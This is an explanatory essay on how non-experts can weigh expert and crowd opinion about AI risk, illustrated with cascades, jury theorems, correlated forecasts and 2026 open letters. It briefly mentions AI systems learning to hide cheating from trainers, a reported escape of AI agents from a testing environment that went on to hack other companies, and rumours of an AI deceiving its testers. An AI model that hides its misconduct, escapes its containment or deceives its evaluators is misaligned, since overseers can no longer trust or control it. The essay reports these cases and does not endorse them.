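Nurses in neonatal intensive care satisfy both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-term political forecasters satisfy neither condition, and Kahneman and Klein cite a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which such experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Confidence is a poor guide to which group a person belongs to. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could foresee how each would perform, but the training school's results showed his assessments were almost worthless.

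Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas some forecasters of AI risk build models and calculate. Calculation can work without intuition, as when astronomers predict eclipses, but it requires either well-tested laws or many similar past cases. Nobody has either for a technology that might wipe out the people who made it.

The two conditions divide AI safety questions into four kinds:

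| Kind of question | Example | Is the environment regular? | Is feedback quick and clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured facts about present systems | Can this model complete a given research task? | Mostly | Yes, often within hours |
| Explanations of how systems behave | Why did the model cheat on the task? | Partly | Sometimes, if researchers can run an experiment |
| Forecasts of unprecedented events | Will AI escape human control? | Nobody knows | No, and it may come too late |
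| Judgements of acceptable risk | What chance of disaster would justify a halt? | The answer depends on values as well as facts | No |

Feedback can mislead even on explanations. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands between patients. AI researchers face a similar danger if a system can misrepresent its own work. They might train it until they no longer see any cheating and conclude that it has stopped, when it has only learned to hide the cheating.

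An engineer who has trained models for ten years has seen thousands of clear results about what systems can do, but none about whether humanity survives them. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. Auditors may be expert at checking unpaid bills but much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail. Neither the professionals nor their audience can easily see where the skill stops, so professionals often stay confident on questions where they are no longer accurate.

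The engineer's knowledge still helps her forecast. She is less likely than a novice to assume that today's systems can do something they can't, and she may notice a trend earlier. But she learned nothing from her thousands of results about how companies and governments will behave, which matters to her forecast as it did to Hinton's estimate. Only a record of her forecasts could show that she is good at forecasting.

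Technical expertise in AI gives a researcher little authority on how much risk is acceptable. If Hinton and LeCun both came to believe that the chance of extinction was 1%, one might still want to halt development while the other wanted to continue for the sake of new medicines. Similarly, a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation carries a 1% chance of death, but she has no special authority on whether being able to walk again is worth that risk to him. Someone who decides how much risk everyone should bear needs good estimates from experts, but also has to compare losses and benefits that fall on different people, which is not a skill people learn by training neural networks.

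### Testing one claim from 2026

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argued that handing AI research over to AI systems could compress years of progress into months or less. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio. Many people will have seen the claim in headlines like Olson's (2026) *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

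Before applying any test, a novice should find out exactly what the experts claimed. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion is possible, and they describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. They write that "some tentative extrapolations" of recent trends point to the automation of months-long research projects by mid-2028. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, presented this as the researchers' own view that AI could automate most such projects within two years, a difference that anyone who can read the paper can spot.

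**Arguments.** The paper considers objections to its own case, though no opponent presents them. Progress might slow because new ideas get harder to find, computing power or data runs short, some tasks are hard to automate, or training runs take months. The paper concedes that it lacks direct evidence on how much the long training runs would matter.

Much depends on a number called r, which compares the growth in research effort with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If r is above 1, progress speeds up after full automation, and if it is below 1, progress fades. The cited estimates, by Ho and Whitfill, are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A novice can confirm that a year's progress would then take about five weeks, since 52 divided by 10 is 5.2, and can see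 that the result depends on two large assumptions. But whether r is above 1 is an esoteric question that a novice can't check.

A non-expert can look at how many experts agree. Twenty-two people from universities, research institutes and rival companies signed the claim, which is impressive. But they signed a single text rather than making 22 separate discoveries, and an author list leaves out anyone who declined to join. LeCun did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. Hinton wrote on 3 October that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe that an intelligence explosion could happen soon, as 董 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. A novice has no easy way to tell whether they changed their minds because of new evidence or because of one another.

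Hinton has a Nobel Prize, but 董 describes this as his first academic paper on AI that improves itself. The estimates of r, one of the most important steps in the argument, come from Ho and Whitfill, who did not write the paper, so Hinton's prize is poor evidence for them. Readers who want to judge that step by credentials would need to look up Ho's and Whitfill's.

**Interests.** Three of the authors are Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they signed in a personal capacity, but they still have a stake in their companies' success. The paper lists another author, Dawn Song, under the University of California, Berkeley, while 정 calls her a Meta vice president for AI research, a role that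 a novice who relied on the author list would miss.

It is hard to say which way these interests push. AI companies may benefit if people think their products are about to transform the world. But GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* proposes that governments consider placing auditors inside those companies and setting a speed limit on progress.

The companies also supplied some of the evidence. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. For now, outsiders have to take that figure largely on trust. Independent auditors could check it, which would improve the conditions of trust in the way Levy has in mind.

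**Track record.** Nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions, because there has never been one. The main claim also has no date by which it could be proved wrong. If nothing has happened by 2040, the authors can still say that it could have. The extrapolation to mid-2028 is much easier to test. In less than two years, anyone will be able to check whether AI systems are completing research projects that take people months, if the authors and their critics agree in advance on which projects count and how much human help to allow.

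These tests give a novice good reason to take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, mainly because the authors are open about the gaps in their evidence. They don't give a reason to settle on a particular probability. The authors' call for urgent action rests partly on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so a reader could accept every figure in the paper and still think that a speed limit would sacrifice too much.

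## How much does agreement among experts add?

Twenty-two people put their names to the paper on an intelligence explosion. Far more signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories, who included senior executives, wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary.

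In the earlier example, the opinion of an expert who was right 80% of the time multiplied a novice's odds by 4. If every signature on a letter did the same, a thousand of them would multiply her odds by 4^1000, a number with 603 digits. She would be almost certain that the letter was right, but this calculation wrongly assumes that every signature adds new information.

### When a second opinion counts

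Goldman worked out exactly when a second believer adds something to the first. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H, and write X(H) and Y(H) for their beliefs. The likelihood ratio of the two beliefs together is:

$$\frac{P(X(H)\ \&\ Y(H) \mid H)}{P(X(H)\ \&\ Y(H) \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X(H) \mid H)}{P(X(H) \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y(H) \mid X(H), H)}{P(Y(H) \mid X(H), \text{not } H)}$$

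This uses only the rule that the probability of two things both happening is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The first fraction on the right is X's likelihood ratio. The second is Y's contribution, which is above 1 only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If it is 1, Y's agreement adds no evidence.

Take an X with a likelihood ratio of 4 and a novice who starts at even odds. Here are three people who might agree with X:

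| Who Y is | Chance that Y agrees if X is right | Chance that Y agrees if X is wrong | Combined likelihood ratio | Novice's confidence in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent equal | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |
| A partly independent colleague | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 86% |
| A blind follower | 1 | 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% |

The independent equal is what philosophers call conditionally independent of X, meaning that once you know whether H is true, you learn nothing more about Y's opinion from X's. Two independent experts who are each right 80% of the time will still give the same answer to 68% of yes-or-no questions, because both are usually right. So a novice can't conclude from frequent agreement alone that experts copy one another.

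Y's agreement can also add nothing even if Y is not a blind follower. If Y agrees with X 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, the second fraction is 0.4 / 0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

Y can do better in two ways. Y might reach the answer by a separate route, such as a different experiment. Or Y might start from X's reasons but look for flaws in them, and accept the conclusion only if it survives. Suppose Y checks X in the second way, always agreeing when X is right and catching half of X's mistakes. Y's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5, or 2, which raises the novice's confidence from 80% to 89%. Goldman thinks that novices may often presume some independence of this kind among scientists, because scientists criticise one another's work.

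Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that if you could have been certain beforehand that two people would reach the same answer, their two answers together are worth only as much as one. The colleague in the table is fairly predictable, since he agrees with X 84% of the time. His agreement therefore moves the novice only from 80% to 86%, whereas his disagreement would have moved her back to 50%. For the same reason, we learn little if a close colleague of Hinton's shares his fears, but we would learn a good deal if the colleague rejected them.

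People who have never met can still give predictable answers if they use the same method. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one woman, Dawn, who goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say that a particular chicken is male and Dawn says that it is female, a bystander should be undecided, because each side relies on a single method. This holds even if each of the millions discovered the strut method alone. Similarly, a thousand AI researchers who all extend the same trend line provide little more evidence than one would, however carefully each of them draws it.

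A highly reliable opinion can still add nothing to the opinions it is based on. Another of Barnett's characters asks three friends for their answers to a logic problem and adopts the majority view. If the friends work independently and each is right 80% of the time, she will be right about 90% of the time. But someone who has already heard from all three friends learns nothing more from her answer. Similarly, a journalist who summarises a field well may be a better guide than most people in it, but shouldn't count as one more expert.

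### Followers who choose their leaders well

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, thinks Goldman gives too little weight to the agreement of followers. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reasoning with the example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know her record rely on her, their trust gives you another reason to believe her forecast, because they may be good judges of meteorologists even though none of them could have made the forecast.

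Suppose you can't tell whether X is an expert who is right 80% of the time or someone who guesses, and you consider both equally likely. X's "yes" raises your confidence in a claim from 50% to 65%. Then you learn that Y, who knows nothing about the subject but has looked into X's past, has decided to believe X. Y would believe 90% of real experts and 30% of guessers, so your probability that X is a real expert rises from 50% to 75%, and your confidence in the claim rises from 65% to 72.5%.

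Y has added something without thinking independently about the claim itself. But even if a thousand followers like Y convinced you that X was a real expert, your confidence in the claim could not go above 80%, because that is how reliable X is.

Coady's reply works if Y could have rejected X, is good at judging people like X, and gives you new information about X. Barnett's example of cheating in an exam illustrates the last condition. If Chad copied Beth's answer, and you learn from this that he thinks highly of her, you have some new evidence that she is right. But if you already knew that he had checked her record and trusted her, the copying adds nothing, because his good opinion of her would be equally good evidence if he had missed the exam.

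Coady argues from cases like the forecaster's that Goldman's principle is false. But in the example above, Y passes Goldman's test, because Y is more likely to follow X when X is right (67%) than when X is wrong (47%). The probabilities differ because real experts are right more often than guessers.

Goldman's formula therefore still holds, but Coady is right that a follower's choice of leader can be evidence. This is easy to miss if you think only of gurus and their disciples.

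### What a majority can do

The best-known argument for trusting large numbers is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, that each member is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that the members' votes are independent. The larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right, and as the group grows without limit this probability approaches 1. For an odd number of members n, it is:

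$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly k members are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority.

If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 25 about 85%. A single judge who is right 80% of the time is more reliable than the group of 11 but less reliable than the group of 25, and a group needs 17 members to be more reliable than she is. On these assumptions, a novice choosing between one brilliant expert and the majority view of a few dozen mediocre ones should go with the majority.

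*Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, explains that the assumptions rarely hold. Jurors who never speak to one another still hear the same witnesses and see the same defendant. If an innocent man looks exactly like the murderer in a security video, most jurors will get the case wrong, and adding more jurors only makes a wrongful conviction more likely.

Within a single case, with all the shared evidence held fixed, the jurors' remaining mistakes may be independent. But you can no longer make the theorem's other assumption, that each juror is more likely than not to be right, because the case might be the one with the video. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem that allows for such cases. If favourable cases are more common than equally unfavourable ones, larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off below 100%.

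For example, suppose that the shared evidence points the right way on 80% of questions, and each judge then has a 70% chance of being right. On the other 20%, the evidence is misleading and each judge has only a 30% chance. A majority of 25 judges will be right about 79% of the time, and adding more judges can't raise that above 80%. One person with separate evidence who has been right 85% of the time would be a better guide than a majority of any size.

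An opinion leader can do similar damage. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a model in which each voter follows the leader with some fixed probability and otherwise votes independently, with probability p of being right. A very large group is sure to be right only if the probability of following the leader is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is one in six when p is 60%. If these voters follow the leader one time in five, each has a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) of being right when the leader is wrong. In a huge group, the majority will then be wrong whenever the leader is, so if the leader is also right 60% of the time, the group is no more reliable than the leader.

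### How many independent experts is a crowd worth?

Experts on AI often give numbers, such as a probability or a date, rather than votes. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. This smaller number, which we can call the effective number of experts, has a low limit no matter how many dependent sources are added.

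It is easiest to calculate when all n experts are equally accurate and every pair of them has the same correlation r between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one expert's error tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same error. If each expert's error has variance σ², the error of their average has variance:

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)r]}{n}$$

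With m independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

As n grows, m approaches 1/r. This is what it gives for groups of different sizes:

| Assumed correlation r | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
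| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The ceiling exists because averaging removes only the errors that experts make separately. At a correlation of 0.3, you can think of 30% of the variance in their errors as coming from something all the experts share, such as a misleading dataset, and that part remains however many experts you ask. Even the average of an unlimited number of them would have a typical error a little over half as large as a single expert's, whereas averaging a hundred independent experts would cut it to a tenth.

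Even a low correlation matters in a large group. At a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to distinguish from zero, a thousand experts are worth only 91 independent ones. Small groups lose proportionally less under the formula. With a correlation of 0.3, the second of two experts still adds about half an independent expert.

### Should experts think for themselves?

Experts can give independent opinions without ignoring one another, which would often mean discarding good evidence. Like the doctor in Dellsén's example of a second opinion, an expert can let her colleagues influence her private beliefs while reporting only her own reading of the evidence. This benefits the people who listen to the whole group, though Dellsén accepts that it may make agreement slower or rarer. It doesn't make the expert herself more accurate, because if her colleagues are as good as she is, she would be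 right just as often by trusting them.

He offers a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is better evidence, other things being equal. It begins with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(H \mid \text{all accept } H) = \frac{P(H) \times P(\text{all accept } H \mid H)}{P(\text{all accept } H)}$$

Dellsén compares a more autonomous group of experts with a less autonomous one. He assumes that each expert is equally likely to accept H, and that the two groups are equally likely to agree on H if it is true. The less autonomous experts tend to accept or reject H together, so they agree on H more often overall. This increases the bottom of the fraction but not the top, so their agreement supports H less.

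The proof is valid, but the second assumption does most of the work. If the less autonomous group agrees on H more often overall, but no more often when H is true, then all its extra agreement must occur when H is false. We could just as well have assumed that the groups were equally likely to agree on H when it was false, and the result would have been reversed. Consider three pairs of experts, each of whom is right 80% of the time, and a claim that starts at 50%:

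| Pair of experts | Chance that both accept H if it is true | Chance that both accept H if it is false | Probability of H once both accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.04 | 94% |
| Tend to fall for the same falsehoods | 0.64 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Tend to recognise the same truths | 0.76 | 0.04 | 95% |

Dellsén also gives a weaker version of the assumption, which lets the less autonomous group agree on truths more often, as long as the group's extra agreement falls disproportionately on falsehoods.

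Whether dependence among experts does harm depends on what they pass to one another. Two researchers looking for signs of deception in an AI system may show each other what they find. If the system is deceptive, this makes them more likely to agree that it is, without either having to take the other's word for it. Dietrich and Spiekermann likewise think that discussion can make a group more reliable, because the added evidence makes people better judges.

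An expert who accepts a conclusion on a colleague's word, without applying her own knowledge to it, may fail to raise an objection that nobody else in the group would have thought of. Independent judgment is therefore most valuable in groups whose members know different things. Ten people with the same training who decide separately are rather like one person who checks her work ten times. A machine-learning researcher, a computer security specialist and an economist are more likely to notice one another's mistakes about AI, provided none of them simply defers to the others.

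Two independent sources can even provide weaker evidence than one source tested twice. *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) describes a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a source is either perfect or answers at random. Suppose a random source says "yes" one time in five, and you think any given source has a 20% chance of being perfect. If you start at even odds and one source says "yes" in two separate tests, your confidence should rise to 88%. If two different sources say "yes" once each, it should rise only to about 84%. A random source would rarely say "yes" twice in a row, so the repetition suggests that this source is perfect.

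This result depends on worthless sources giving a new random answer each time. François Claveau considered sources that always give the same answer, like a broken gauge. A second "yes" from such a source adds nothing, and two fully independent sources are always better than one. Claveau still found cases where making sources gradually more independent weakened the evidence, but Landes argues that Claveau measured independence inconsistently, and these cases disappear under Landes's own measure.

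People who give opinions about AI are usually more like the gauge. If LeCun dismisses the danger in ten interviews, he hasn't reached his conclusion ten separate times. A laboratory that repeats an experiment on new systems is closer to Bovens and Hartmann's model, and in that case it can make sense to get a second result from the same team before asking another team.

### What the thousandth signature adds

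In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei all signed it. The statement gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both agree with it. The signatures were good evidence that leading figures in the field took the danger seriously, but a novice could not use them to estimate how large it was.

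"Pacing the Frontier" makes a more specific request, urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict exactly how much this will speed up progress. A person could sign this without expecting a catastrophe or being sure that a slowdown will ever be needed.

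SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The increase probably didn't persuade any reader who was unmoved by the first number.

SiliconANGLE reported that all the original signatories worked at companies building frontier models. They probably rely on many of the same tests and research papers, and they had just seen the same alarming news. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident rattled even Altman, who usually favours moving fast. If the incident was a poor guide to where AI is heading, it may have misled hundreds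 of signatories at once. Some may also have signed because of the names already on the list, which would make part of the total an information cascade.

The signatories' views are also likely to be somewhat independent, because they work for rival companies and have used different unreleased systems. An engineer at Anthropic and another at Google may have become worried because of separate experiences. Their employers' interests may also have influenced who signed, but whether those interests made signing more or less likely is a separate question.

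Nobody has measured the correlation between the signatories' errors, so any figure for it is an assumption. Suppose we asked each signatory when AI will be able to do most AI research, since a signature doesn't give a numerical estimate. If the correlation between their errors were 0.3, the first thousand signatories would be as informative as about 3.3 independent experts, and the thousandth would add about 0.000008 of one. If the correlation were 0.01, the thousandth would still add less than a hundredth of an independent expert.

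It is more realistic to assume that colleagues have more in common than people at rival companies. Suppose a thousand signatories come equally from five companies, and assume their errors have a correlation of 0.5 between colleagues and 0.2 between people at different companies. One signatory from each company would be worth about 2.8 independent experts, and all thousand would be worth about 3.8, so the other 995 would add about as much as one independent expert. One equally accurate outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add almost as much.

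The thousandth signature is worth more as evidence of what people in the industry want. thezvi found the letter encouraging partly because it proved that such a letter could get this much support. A government that wonders whether AI companies would cooperate with a slowdown has reason to care whether ten or a thousand of their employees asked for one, although even a thousand is a small fraction of their staff.

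## What happens when experts defer to one another?

More than a thousand people signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. Suppose an engineer who read it later had doubts but signed because she thought so many insiders were unlikely to be wrong. Her signature would then encourage the next reader, who would know nothing of her doubts. Economists call this an information cascade, in which each person follows those before them, so later agreement adds no evidence. A cascade can start even if everyone in it is sensible and honest.

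### How a cascade starts

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch built a well-known model of cascades in 1992. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the model and later work. In the model, people face the same choice one after another. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence nobody else can see. Each person also sees what earlier people chose, but not the signals behind those choices.

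Suppose researchers take turns announcing whether a new training method is safe. At the start, the method is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each researcher has run a private test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and each wants only to be right.

1. Ann goes first and has only her own test to go on. It comes out "safe", so she says "safe", and everyone can infer her result.
2. If Bob's test also comes out "safe", he agrees with Ann. If it comes out "unsafe", the two results cancel and he tosses a coin. Either way, suppose he says "safe".
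3. Carol has now heard "safe" twice. Ann's answer multiplies the odds of safety by 4. Bob's multiplies them by only 1.5, because after hearing Ann he had a 90% chance of saying "safe" if the method is safe and a 60% chance if it isn't. The odds are therefore 6 to 1. If Carol's own test comes out "unsafe", it divides the odds by 4 and leaves them at 1.5 to 1, still in favour of safety. So she says "safe" whatever her test shows.
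4. Dan realises that Carol would have said "safe" in any case, so he learns nothing from her. He faces the same odds of 6 to 1 and also ignores his own test, as does everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob had disagreed, Carol would have known that their results cancelled out, and she would have relied on her own result, as Ann did. But Ann and Bob agree 84% of the time, so the cascade usually starts with Carol.

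The thousandth researcher is then no better informed than the third. If p is the chance that each test is right, the chance that a cascade settles on the right answer is:

$$P(\text{correct cascade}) = \frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

The chance that the researchers settle on the right conclusion is about 86% if their tests are right 80% of the time. If the tests are right 60% of the time, it is about 63%, compared with 85% for the majority of 25 independent judges in the earlier example. If the researchers had announced their test results instead of their conclusions, a long enough line of them would almost certainly have found the truth.

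The order in which people speak matters too. If the first two tests come out "safe" and the next two "unsafe", the group may well settle on "safe", whereas the same four results in the opposite order may well lead it to settle on "unsafe".

A respected expert who goes first can make the group less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's test is right 81% of the time, while the others' tests are right 80% of the time. Bob and everyone after him will now follow Ann even when their own tests disagree. The whole line depends on her test alone and is right 81% of the time, down from 86%. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the juniors from simply following their elders. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that some courts still do this.

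People who trust themselves a little too much can help the group. If Bob always went by his own test instead of tossing a coin, Carol would learn both test results, and two answers of "safe" would give her odds of 16 to 1. Bob would be no less accurate than if he had tossed the coin.

A single published test can end even a long cascade. If a laboratory publishes one more test of the same quality and the result is "unsafe", the odds fall from 6:1 to 1.5:1, and the next researcher will go by her own test again. On this model, expert opinion can change suddenly without strong new evidence.

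The model also depends on people giving only a yes or a no. Carol says "safe" whether she thinks the chance of safety is 60% or 96%. If she gave the number, everyone could work out what her test had shown. An expert's published probability can therefore reveal information that a signature on a letter does not.

Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence of similar behaviour outside the model. Patients refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them, and in an experiment, professional traders in Chicago followed other people's mistakes instead of their own information. AI researchers publish experiments and argue about them, so a pure cascade among specialists seems unlikely. A cascade is more plausible among people who see who has signed a letter but don't read the research.

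### What happens when people see one another's estimates?

Experts on AI often exchange numbers, and they don't all reason as carefully as Carol. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what ordinary people do with other people's estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how long the Swiss-Italian border is and how many assaults there were in Switzerland in 2006. The students were split into 12 groups of 12, sat in isolated cubicles and answered each question five times.

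For two of the questions, the students did not see anyone else's answers. For two others, they saw the group's average after each round, and for the remaining two they saw everyone's individual answers. They earned money only for answers close to the truth, so they had no financial reason to conform.

Seeing other people's answers greatly narrowed the spread of estimates without significantly reducing the group's error. The students nevertheless became more confident.

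A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the true answer is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140, so their average is 110. They see each other's guesses and move to 105 and 115. Each is now closer to the truth, but the average is still 110. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that holds for squared errors:

$$\text{error of the average} = \text{average individual error} - \text{diversity}$$

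Diversity here is the average squared distance between the guesses and their mean. In the example, the identity gives 1,000 − 900 = 100 before the exchange and 125 − 25 = 100 after it. The average individual squared error and the diversity fell by the same amount, so the squared error of the mean guess did not change.

An outsider is now worse off, because the first pair of guesses correctly suggested that the answer lay between 80 and 140, while the second pair wrongly suggests that it lies between 105 and 115. A government that consults a panel of AI experts may be better informed if it collects their estimates before they meet as well as afterwards.

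Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion about influence. They randomly assigned participants to a network with a dominant centre, a network without one, or a control group, and compared participants' estimates before and after they saw other people's. Estimates reliably improved in groups without a centre. According to the summary in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, groups were more likely to become less accurate when a central person had much more influence than the others.

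This may be partly because some people are harder to influence than others. Suppose the true answer is 100, and Mia guesses 90, Noah 150 and Omar 180, for an average of 140. Mia is the most accurate and the most stubborn. She moves one fifth of the way towards any estimate she sees, while the other two move halfway.

| What people see | Mia | Noah | Omar | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the group's average | 100 | 145 | 160 | 135 |
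| Mia is at the centre | 105 | 120 | 135 | 120 |
| Omar is at the centre | 108 | 165 | 150 | 141 |

In a group of three with one person at the centre, the other two see only that person's guess, while the central person sees the average of theirs. The result depends heavily on who is at the centre. A group without a centre improves because its most accurate member changes their guess the least.

A dominant centre also wastes the main advantage of a crowd, which is that separate errors cancel. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, describe a group's final estimate as:

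$$\text{group estimate} = \omega\, a_1 + (1-\omega)\,\bar{a}$$

Here a₁ is the central person's first guess, ā is the average of everyone's first guesses, and ω is the central person's extra weight. If 50 people make independent and equally large errors and ω is one third, the estimate is only as accurate as the average of about eight people's guesses. The effective number of experts is again smaller than the actual number, this time because of one person's influence.

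The presence or absence of a centre cannot explain why Lorenz and colleagues found no clear improvement, because their groups had no built-in centre either. One possible reason is that each condition produced only 24 group answers, which could have made a modest gain hard to detect. The error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average, but the statistical tests only partly supported this.

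There were 9,272 assaults. Half of the students' first guesses were 4,000 or fewer, but a few wild ones pulled the average up to 135,051. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured the group's accuracy with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge numbers and was 6,039. The ordinary average that some students saw was far too high, though it could still move someone with a low guess in the right direction.

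Almaatouq and colleagues argue that patterns like this explain much of the conflict between experiments. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in all. Groups with more centralised influence made smaller errors than other groups when first guesses had a long tail of very high numbers, but larger errors when the guesses were spread more evenly. In the assault example, a leader who guessed 4,000 would have pulled the group's average down towards the truth.

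Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, treats centralisation as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. The reanalysis gives good reason to think that centralisation matters, but not that it is always harmful. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) likewise found, using a mathematical model, that the benefit of influence depends on how accurate and varied the initial opinions are.

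Forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone may have long tails too, because a few people will name very distant dates. A group can deal with those without a leader by using the median. In the assault example, the median was 57% too low, while the average was more than 1,300% too high.

### Hearing about evidence third-hand

A novice who knew exactly how experts had influenced one another might try to correct for that influence with Bayes' rule. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, show how this works in simple cases and why it is difficult in a network of people.

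In their example, your friends Alex and Jessie both tell you that there will be a storm tomorrow. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and suppose each friend also passes a forecast on correctly 80% of the time. If you begin at 50%, hearing Alex should raise your confidence to 68%. Jessie's report should then raise it to 82% if she heard a separate forecast, but only to 76% if they both heard the same one. Her report is still useful in that case because it makes it less likely that Alex misheard.

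You can calculate the probability of the storm with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events affect which others. For each event, you supply the probabilities of its outcomes given the events whose arrows point to it.

Now suppose that Alex and Jessie talk to Danny, and you hear only from Danny. You have to estimate how likely he is to predict a storm given each combination of predictions he might hear from them. Pilditch and colleagues assume a 70% chance if both predict a storm, 30% if neither does and 50% if they disagree. With these numbers, Danny's report should change your mind by the same amount whether his friends heard one forecast or two, so the difference between 76% and 82% disappears.

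Pilditch and colleagues attribute this to using the same probabilities for Danny in both cases, but that doesn't fully explain it. Suppose instead that, in both cases, Danny predicts a storm 90% of the time when both friends do, and otherwise only 10% of the time. His prediction should then raise your confidence to 72% if they heard separate forecasts and 69% if they heard the same one. So in a Bayesian network, the effect of Danny's prediction can sometimes depend on whether his friends shared a forecast.

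Their more important point still holds. You wanted the theory to work out how Danny ought to combine two reports that might share a source, but the probabilities you supply only describe how he actually behaves. He may discount the second report if he recognises that both rely on the same forecast, or count the same evidence twice if he doesn't. You have to know which he does before you can calculate how much to trust him.

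In large networks, nobody knows everyone their sources have talked to, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. The usual diagrams also can't contain loops, but experts respond to one another. Many simulations avoid these difficulties by assuming that everyone's sources are independent, which leaves the simulated people with more extreme beliefs than their evidence supports.

Pilditch and colleagues suggest simpler remedies, such as passing on more detail. If three neighbours each tell you that someone saw a bear, you might think there were three sightings, but if they all say that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10 p.m., you know there was one. Similarly, if people repeating a rumour that an AI system has deceived its testers say which system and which test, listeners can tell whether they are hearing about the same incident.

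### How people in AI safety argue about deference

For years, people who work on AI safety have debated their own habits of deferring to others. Much of the debate has taken place online among members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

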